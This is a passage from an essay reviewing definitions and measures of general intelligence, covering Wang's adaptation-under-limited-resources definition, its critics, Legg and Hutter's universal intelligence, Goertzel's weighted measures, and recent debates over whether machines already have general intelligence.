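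Crosby and Shevlin describe a "resilient expert", which has so much knowledge and so many backup methods that it never runs short. Their example is the bee, which navigates by landmarks, the position of the sun, the polarization of light on overcast days and a running record of its own speed and direction, so it rarely if ever lacks what it needs to find its way. They quote Wang's caveat that his assumption of insufficient knowledge and resources (AIKR) need not hold for every task, and then ask the reader to imagine a system as well equipped in every domain as the bee is in navigation.

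Whether this is a counterexample depends on how the expert got its knowledge. If it learned what it knows, it was adapting with insufficient knowledge at the time, and presumably it still could. Wang's full definition requires only the *capacity* to adapt. Rapaport reports a remark by his colleague Daniel Schlegel that without the word "capacity", an action would stop being intelligent once the system understood the task well enough not to need to adapt.

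If evolution or an engineer supplied the knowledge, Wang would call the expert's ability instinct or computation, however impressive it was. His book applies the same reasoning to the "AI effect", the tendency to stop calling a problem AI once a program has solved it. Many AI researchers resent this, but Wang considers it "just fair", because a solved problem needs only computation. His position is consistent, but many people would find it odd to say that a machine had no intelligence if it could handle everything it met.

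Crosby and Shevlin's "fragile genius", who has the opposite problem, composes dazzling symphonies but can't reliably get fed or dressed without help. They add that most of us are fragile geniuses, since we would struggle to find food or build shelter without our culture and technology, yet modern life doesn't require less intelligence than Neolithic life did.

The composer is a weaker counterexample than the resilient expert. Nobody has an algorithm for writing a great symphony, so the composer works with insufficient knowledge every day when composing, though not when cooking. Wang's definition doesn't explain why we call this person a genius. That depends on how hard the task is and how well the composer does it, and Crosby and Shevlin want to give both a larger role. Wang's 2022 report supplies an answer: the quality of the symphonies measures skill, while intelligence is closer to the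 speed at which the composer learned to write them. The disagreement is then mostly about which of these two real quantities to call intelligence. Crosby and Shevlin wrote that Wang's definition scores well on all four of Carnap's criteria.

Crosby and Shevlin also wanted the definition to allow for deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from rewards by trial and error. Wang had suggested that the optimality of many machine learning algorithms conflicts with AIKR. They replied that the proofs of optimality assume conditions that rarely hold in practice, such as an agent being able to observe the complete state of its environment. Some researchers in the field were already aiming at lifelong, open-ended learning. In 2020 Crosby and Shevlin thought that goal was a long way off, partly because a network that learned something new could abruptly forget what it had learned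 before.

Richard Sutton preferred a definition based entirely on achievement. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The phrase "computational part" presumably keeps a robot from counting as more intelligent because it has a stronger arm. It is difficult, however, to decide what has a goal. *John McCarthy's Definition of Intelligence* (Sutton, 2020) argues that this depends on the observer. A thermostat's owner finds it useful to think of it as trying to keep the room warm, but a repairer has to think about its mechanism instead of a goal. Sutton says that a system achieves goals if it is more useful to understand it through outcomes than through mechanisms. He had made the same argument in a blog post, *The Definition of Intelligence* (Sutton, 2016), using an idea from the philosopher Daniel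 Dennett.

By this standard, the fixed delivery planner has at least a little intelligence, because its dispatchers will naturally think of it as looking for a fast route. Wang would say it has none. The two definitions suit different people. Sutton's works for an observer who sees only what a system accomplishes, but a designer would learn little from it about what to build. It also implies, oddly, that a system might no longer have goals for an engineer who came to understand it better.

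### Do limited resources belong in the definition?

Shane Legg also contributed a commentary. Legg and Hutter (2007) had rejected resource limits in definitions of intelligence, and used Wang's definition as an example of what they considered a mistake. They gave two thought experiments. If somebody discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computing, it would be odd to say that the resulting machines were not intelligent because they had so much power. And if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we wouldn't consider it more intelligent than a human merely because its brain was smaller.

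Wang's definition still covers a powerful machine, as long as its resources are finite and it does not refuse tasks beyond its range. More power changes which tasks are too hard, but some tasks always remain too hard. A computer a million times faster than the one that needed 77 years to check every route through 20 stops would finish in about 40 minutes, but it would need almost 500 years for 25 stops.

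The rat example is harder to answer. Wang's definition requires a system to cope with limits, and it doesn't divide performance by brain size. But in his 2022 report he says that if two versions of NARS differ only in how efficiently they use time and memory, the more efficient one is more intelligent, and that comparing NARS with a person or an animal is much like comparing two versions of NARS. Together, these statements seem to imply that the rat is more intelligent than the human. So the example counts somewhat against the way Wang ranks systems, though not against his definition.

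Legg and Hutter also objected that mentioning limits might be superfluous, since every real machine has them. Wang answers this well in his book. Most programs have limited resources that are enough for everything they attempt, and when the resources run out, a person has to step in. If a disk is full, the user decides what to delete. If an algorithm takes three seconds, the user gets nothing after two. Wang requires the system to manage the shortage itself.

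Legg and Hutter can treat AIXI, which has unlimited computation, as an ideal that real systems approach as they improve. Wang replies that a system designed to work with limited resources doesn't necessarily become more like AIXI when it gets more of them, because the right way to behave is different when resources are unlimited. He says this would be true whichever of the two systems deserved to be called intelligent. If he is right, AIXI could still be useful for defining a perfect score, but it would be a poor guide for engineers.

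### Is "adaptation" too loose?

Stone complained that Wang's definition cannot be understood on its own. The phrase "adapt to its environment" implies nothing in particular about beliefs, actions or tasks, and readers need two and a half pages of explanation to learn what "insufficient knowledge and resources" means. Stone thought this violated Carnap's requirement of exactness. Rapaport, however, thought that any one-sentence definition is good only for a dictionary or a quick overview, and Thórisson argued that working definitions of complicated things should often be longer, because a very compact one may leave out something essential. Stone's complaint would apply to almost any short definition of intelligence, but it is still fair to make it against Wang because he chose exactness as a test.

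Thórisson's commentary is the friendliest of those discussed here. He was one of the editors of the issue and had written papers with Wang, and he calls the definition the most important one so far. He worries that the word "adaptation" also covers sand taking the shape of a bucket and species adapting by natural selection, both of which Wang's explanation already excludes.

Thórisson would therefore say "discretionarily constrained adaptation". He means that the agent, or somebody else, can freely impose conditions on how the adaptation proceeds. We can tell a person to wash the dishes without breaking them, or to wash them before noon, but we can't give evolution instructions like these. An intelligent agent can also invent its own constraints, such as grading papers in the morning to leave the afternoon free for writing. Thórisson thinks this takes reasoning, because there are far too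 many possibilities to try them all. For example, we don't need to test a pair of rollerblades to dismiss a claim that the brand lets people skate through walls.

An animal that learned quickly from experience but couldn't take on arbitrary new constraints would satisfy Wang's wording and probably fail Thórisson's, so Thórisson's version does more than clarify Wang's. But it has the same purpose, and it refines Wang's definition without refuting it.

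Thórisson also argues, under the heading "Novelty Demands Generality", that intelligence should be general. Because nobody can prepare for every situation, an agent always lacks some knowledge and has to work out new sequences of actions, which he calls programs, as it goes along. He measures generality by how much variety, complexity and novelty the agent can handle. His argument shows that a fixed list of responses won't be enough, but not how much generality an agent needs, because novelty comes in degrees, as he acknowledges. A robot vacuum cleaner meets a slightly different arrangement of chairs every day and needs only a little generality to cope with that.

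### Chollet's alternative

François Chollet, another of the commentators, published his own definition in the same year as Wang's article. *On the measure of intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The measure accounts for what the system knew at the start (its priors), how much experience it has had, and how far the new tasks differ from those it has already met (their generalization difficulty). A system that does well after years of practice on nearly identical tasks therefore scores low.

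Chollet's measure is close to Wang's later idea of measuring how fast a score rises, but the two can give different results. Suppose two delivery planners start with the same knowledge and both improve from 30 to 70 points in a year, one after 1,000 deliveries and the other after 100,000. Wang's formula rates them equally because their scores rise at the same rate over time. Chollet's measure rates the first as far more intelligent because it learned as much from a hundredth of the experience. Chollet's measure seems better here, since the rate over time depends partly on how many deliveries the company had.

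Chollet's definition is also easier to turn into a test. He based the puzzles in ARC on an explicit list of priors, meant to be as close as possible to those people are born with, so that humans and machines could compete fairly. Wang's objection to ARC's reliance on vision applies to the test, not the definition. More importantly, Chollet measures efficiency over some scope of tasks, while Wang requires a system to be open to tasks of any content. Somebody has to choose the scope, and a planner that learns new cities quickly but new kinds of cargo slowly could rank first or last depending on that choice.

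*Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (2022) follows Chollet in requiring adaptation to "unknown unknowns" across an unknown range of tasks, but uses "adapt" in a sense closer to Wang's. The survey *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) traces Chollet's definition back to Legg and Hutter's and criticizes both as highly subjective because they treat intelligence as a property of software, which can act on the world only through an interpreter. It adopts Wang's definition instead, shortened to "adaptation with limited resources", which omits insufficient knowledge and with it Wang's requirement that a system be open to tasks nobody foresaw.

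## Is generality one capacity, or does it depend on the environment?

To measure how general a system is, researchers have to decide how much success in one environment makes up for failure in another. Legg and Hutter proposed weights that were supposed to be neutral. Goertzel replaced them with weights that depend on which environments and goals matter, so changing the weights can reverse the ranking of two systems.

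### Legg and Hutter's sum over all environments

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter describe an agent and an environment that take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins, the agent guesses how many heads will come up, and a correct guess earns a dollar. Nobody has to tell the agent its goal, because the rewards define it. The agent's intelligence is:

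Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, meaning any rule that picks the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is one environment.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in μ.
- K(μ) is the complexity of μ: the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it to a chosen computer, the "reference machine".

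Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so an environment with a 20-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 30-bit description. The weights cannot all be equal, because infinitely many equal positive weights would not have a finite total. Legg and Hutter favored simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, nearly everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that, on average, rewards agents for reasoning this way.

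The formula gives Deep Blue a very low score, because it plays one complicated game very well and can do nothing else. A crude program that records which actions have worked in the past would score higher. This matches the usual distinction between narrow and general systems. But a realistic setting such as a hospital presumably needs a very long description, so the formula would give it almost no weight compared with coin games. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the justification for the mathematics. In practice, any test also has to approximate K, because no program can compute it exactly.

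### Goertzel's weights

People and practical AI systems are partly general and partly specialized for the places they work in. Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, proposed measures that allow for this. He restated them in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2021), where pragmatic general intelligence is:

Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × τ(g, μ, T) × V(π, μ, g, T), summed over environments μ, goals g and time intervals T

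Here ν(μ) is the probability of the environment, and γ(g, μ) is the weight of a goal in that environment. The term τ is 1 if T is a sensible length of time for judging that goal, and 0 otherwise. V is again the expected reward. Goertzel separates goals from environments, so the same kitchen can be used for making coffee or for cleaning, with a different weight on each goal.

Suppose two delivery planners work in three environments: ordinary days, days with road closures, and days with unfamiliar cargo. Planner 1 scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. Planner 2 scores 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8. A parcel company weights the environments 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, while a disaster relief agency, which handles unfamiliar cargo most of the time, weights them 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7.

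| | Parcel company's weights | Relief agency's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Planner 1: intelligence | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Planner 2: intelligence | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Planner 1: breadth | 1.11 bits | 1.46 bits |
| Planner 2: breadth | 1.54 bits | 0.94 bits |

For the parcel company, Planner 1 scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 and is the more intelligent planner. For the relief agency, Planner 2 is more than twice as intelligent as Planner 1, even though neither planner has changed.

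Goertzel's second measure, efficient pragmatic general intelligence, divides each term by the computational resources the agent used. If Planner 1 used twice as much computation as Planner 2, its score would fall from 0.74 to 0.37, and the parcel company too would prefer Planner 2.

The breadth figures in the table come from a third formula. Goertzel takes each environment's share of the agent's weighted, resource-adjusted score and calculates the entropy of those shares, −Σ p log₂ p, which is highest when the shares are equal. With three environments the maximum is 1.58 bits. (The table assumes that both planners use one unit of resources throughout.)

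Separating breadth from skill is useful, but breadth under this formula still depends on the weights. Planner 2 is broader for the parcel company, and Planner 1 is broader for the relief agency. The formula also leaves out the overall level of performance, so a planner that scored 0.01 everywhere would be as broad as one that scored 0.9 everywhere. Breadth is therefore informative only alongside a measure of performance.

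### Does simplicity settle the weights?

Legg and Hutter could reply that the parcel company and the relief agency are measuring usefulness to themselves, while the universal weights don't depend on any organization's needs. But K depends on the choice of reference machine, which is like the choice of a programming language, since a description that is short in one language may be long in another.

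Legg and Hutter knew this, and argued that it hardly matters. A program can translate one language into the other, so switching languages adds at most a fixed number of bits to any description. This argument works well for predicting a sequence of symbols, because the switch changes the number of errors by at most a constant. But K is an exponent in the intelligence formula, so a difference of 10 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024.

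Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of reference machine can almost entirely determine an agent's score. They describe an environment in which the agent's first action leads either to "heaven", with the maximum reward forever, or to "hell", with no reward ever. They then choose a reference machine that puts 99.9 percent of the weight on this environment. An agent that happens to start with the right action scores more than 0.999, and one that starts with the wrong action scores less than 0.001.

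Whoever chooses the reference machine can look up AIXI's first action and make it the wrong one, so that AIXI, which is supposed to be the ideal agent, scores close to zero. Leike and Hutter also proved that any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, gets almost the highest possible score under some reference machine.

These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that people should consider them unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to average over all machines according to how easily they simulate one another, but no such average exists. Another idea is to require a short translation to and from some familiar machine, but then somebody has to choose the familiar machine. Legg and Hutter had rejected one way of valuing future rewards because it made the definition of intelligence depend on a free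 parameter, and they wanted a single definition. The reference machine seems to be a free parameter too.

One way to rank agents without weighting environments is to call one agent more intelligent than another only if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent meets this standard against another across all computable environments. For any two agents that behave differently, there is an environment that leads both to the point where they first diverge, then rewards one forever and gives the other nothing.

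The result is less discouraging for a limited set of environments. A third planner that scored 0.9 in all three would beat Planners 1 and 2 whatever positive weights the customer used. Wang points out that things can be comparable without being measurable, because a ranking may cover some pairs and not others. Some systems are more capable than others in every environment anyone cares about. When two systems have different strengths, though, somebody has to choose the weights, and Goertzel's formula at least makes that choice explicit.

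### One mechanism or one number

People who ask whether general intelligence is "one thing" may be asking whether a single mechanism produces broad ability, or whether a single number can rank systems by it. The two questions can have different answers. Legg and Hutter offer a single number but don't restrict how an agent works, so a huge collection of special-purpose programs could score well. Conversely, two copies of the same learning program could develop in different environments and end up like the two planners, with no neutral way to rank their skills.

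Wang builds NARS around a single reasoning process and believes that general intelligence comes from one mechanism, or at least one principle. He is more cautious about assigning numbers to intelligence and prefers rankings to measurements.

Goertzel and Monroe, in *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence*, argue that any real system with limited resources will combine general principles with specific structures that reflect the tasks and environments it developed in. On this view, the environment affects how a mind works as well as how its intelligence is measured. Goertzel also expects a practical system to need several learning processes for different kinds of knowledge. He uses the term "cognitive synergy" for their cooperation, in which a process that gets stuck can be helped by others that have access to its intermediate results.

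Goertzel wrote in 2021 that intelligence has no "single scalar or vectorial quantification", meaning that neither one number nor a list of numbers can capture it. He had already published three formulas for intelligence, but he regards skill at achieving goals as only one aspect of it. He would also consider a system's joy, growth and choice, which he defines in terms of patterns that persist, appear or refer to themselves.

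Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, rejects both the single mechanism and the single number. He called his commentary on Wang's definition *Intelligence Is Not One Thing*. Winfield (2017), in *How Intelligent is your Intelligent Robot?*, had already proposed four kinds of intelligence:

- *Morphological* intelligence comes from the body. A robot gripper made from a balloon full of coffee grounds can hold all sorts of objects with very little control, because the grounds stiffen when a pump removes the air.
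- *Swarm* intelligence comes from many individuals that follow local cues with nobody in charge, as when termites build a mound.
- *Individual* intelligence covers instinctive responses and learning by trial and error.
- *Social* intelligence is the ability to learn from others by imitation or instruction.

Winfield plots four kinds of intelligence on separate axes: morphological, swarm, individual and social. He rates humans far above ants on individual and social intelligence, but below them on swarm intelligence and arguably on morphological intelligence. None of his example robots scored on more than two axes, while the animals he compared with humans scored on at least three. He admits that the values are crude guesses, and he isn't sure how anyone would measure them.

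His diagram illustrates why a single ranking is difficult, but it is weaker evidence about mechanisms. The same learning procedure might support both imitation and trial and error, so two of his axes could have one cause. Researchers who accept McCarthy's restriction to the "computational part" of achieving goals would probably leave out the coffee balloon.

### Recent arguments about a single scale

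In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue against the idea of a line running from narrow AI through human-level AI to superintelligence. They accept that general intelligence is roughly the ability to achieve many goals in many environments, but they deny that it is a unified capacity or that anyone can reduce it to one number without making arbitrary choices. If one researcher listed every type of task, weighted them and calculated that a system has an intelligence of 3.56, another could choose equally plausible weights and get a very different answer.

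A human standard doesn't help much, because people also depend on a narrow range of conditions. We would achieve few of our goals in the deep sea or in interstellar space, and we can't detect electric fields in water as some fish can. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be "strange", sometimes showing superhuman insight and making elementary mistakes in the same domain. If so, neither one silly error nor a high IQ score is enough to establish whether a system has general intelligence.

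They also rely on Gardner's view that the human mind consists of more specialized abilities, but their argument about weights doesn't need it. Even if one mechanism produced vision, grasping and verbal reasoning, a researcher would still have to decide how much weight to give each. They grant that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure, so they accept that some comparisons hold under nearly all weightings.

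In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose measuring generality directly instead of trying to measure intelligence. They found that the language models with the best scores on ARC, Chollet's puzzles, were not always the ones people preferred in LMArena, where users compare models' answers. They define generality as a model's average performance over a distribution of tasks. This definition doesn't assume that the tasks stay fixed or that a hidden quality called intelligence explains the results.

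Dhar and colleagues are right that one can measure breadth without a theory of its cause. But their average depends on the distribution of tasks, just as Goertzel's depends on his weights. They ask for a "diverse and representative" sample, and the parcel company and the relief agency would disagree about what it should represent. A theory of the cause could also help predict how a model will do on tasks outside the sample.

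Dhar and colleagues recognize that two models can have the same average even if one fails on hard tasks and the other on trivial ones. So they also measure how widely a model's successes spread along the scale from easy to hard, and treat a small spread as a sign of generality. As written, their formula gives a generality of about 3.5 to a model that solves every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder, but only about 1.2 to one that solves every task up to difficulty 2. The second model can do everything the first can and more, so the formula can't be measuring what most people mean by generality.

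Other researchers think we can decide whether machines have general intelligence without first settling how to measure it. In February 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in *Nature* that general intelligence in machines is already here. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they concede that any exact threshold is arbitrary but say that people can recognize clear cases without one, such as humans, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't. We judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and Chen and colleagues want us to judge machines the same way. By that standard, they say, current language models have provided more evidence than we normally ask of a person.

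In the comments on Daily Nous, Daniel Story pointed out a tension in their case. They define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. But they answer critics who say that some of those tasks involve moving a body by calling the demand for a body an anthropocentric bias. In Goertzel's terms, they take their goals from human life and set the weight of the physical ones to zero. They are entitled to choose those weights, but others can reasonably choose differently and reach the opposite verdict.

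The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected to judging intelligence by behavior at all, because a huge table of stored answers could in principle pass any typed test without being intelligent. What we can conclude from a system's answers therefore depends on what we know about how it works. This objection is strong against anyone who defines intelligence by behavior. It is weaker against Chen and his colleagues, who appeal to accumulated evidence, because a table can't supply the proof of an open theorem unless somebody has already found the proof and put it there.

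The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that people easily mistake intelligence for "one sort of thing", as the history of intelligence testing shows. But Chen and his colleagues could accept that general intelligence has many components, because they need only show that a system has enough of them.

### What uneven abilities show

Current AI systems are uneven in the way Chilson and Schwitzgebel expected. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse*. Anthropic's Fable had already found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra, which the mathematician Terence Tao explained in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026).

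Ordinary paid work has proved harder. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported that reviewers judged Fable 5.2's work to be at least as good as a human professional's on 41.3 percent of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

This makes it difficult to place such a system above or below "human level" on one scale. A mathematics institute and a design agency could rank it quite differently against their staff from the same results. The 41.3 percent figure is also hard to compare with one person's ability, because different professionals did the different projects. Few individual freelancers could match the professional standard across all of them, so a model that fails more than half of the index isn't necessarily less general than a typical person.

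Comparisons between AI systems are often easier. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. AI systems have also become much better at mathematics since then. If a newer system does better at nearly everything, almost any weights will put it ahead, and a single number is a harmless summary. The number is misleading when people compare systems with different strengths, such as a language model and a person.

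Unevenness is much weaker evidence about mechanisms. One learning mechanism can produce uneven skills if it gets better feedback in some domains than in others. For example, a computer can check many mathematical proofs automatically, but it is harder to check whether a client will like an animation. Equally good performance across domains wouldn't prove that there was one mechanism either, because engineers could build a separate program for each task. Experiments on transfer would provide more useful evidence. In these, researchers train a model in one domain and test whether it improves in very different ones.

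Goertzel has long doubted that language models alone will be enough for AGI. In his 2021 review he complained that developers of neural networks made little attempt to derive their designs from an overall conception of the mind. In *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) he argued that incrementally improving models like GPT-4 would not lead to human-level AGI with realistic amounts of computing power, though such models could be significant parts of a larger system. This fits his belief that general intelligence needs several cooperating processes. Progress since 2023 has made his prediction look doubtful but hasn't refuted it. Today's agents combine language models with tools, memory and extensive training by trial and error, and it isn't obvious whether Goertzel should count them as improved language models or as the larger systems he had in mind.
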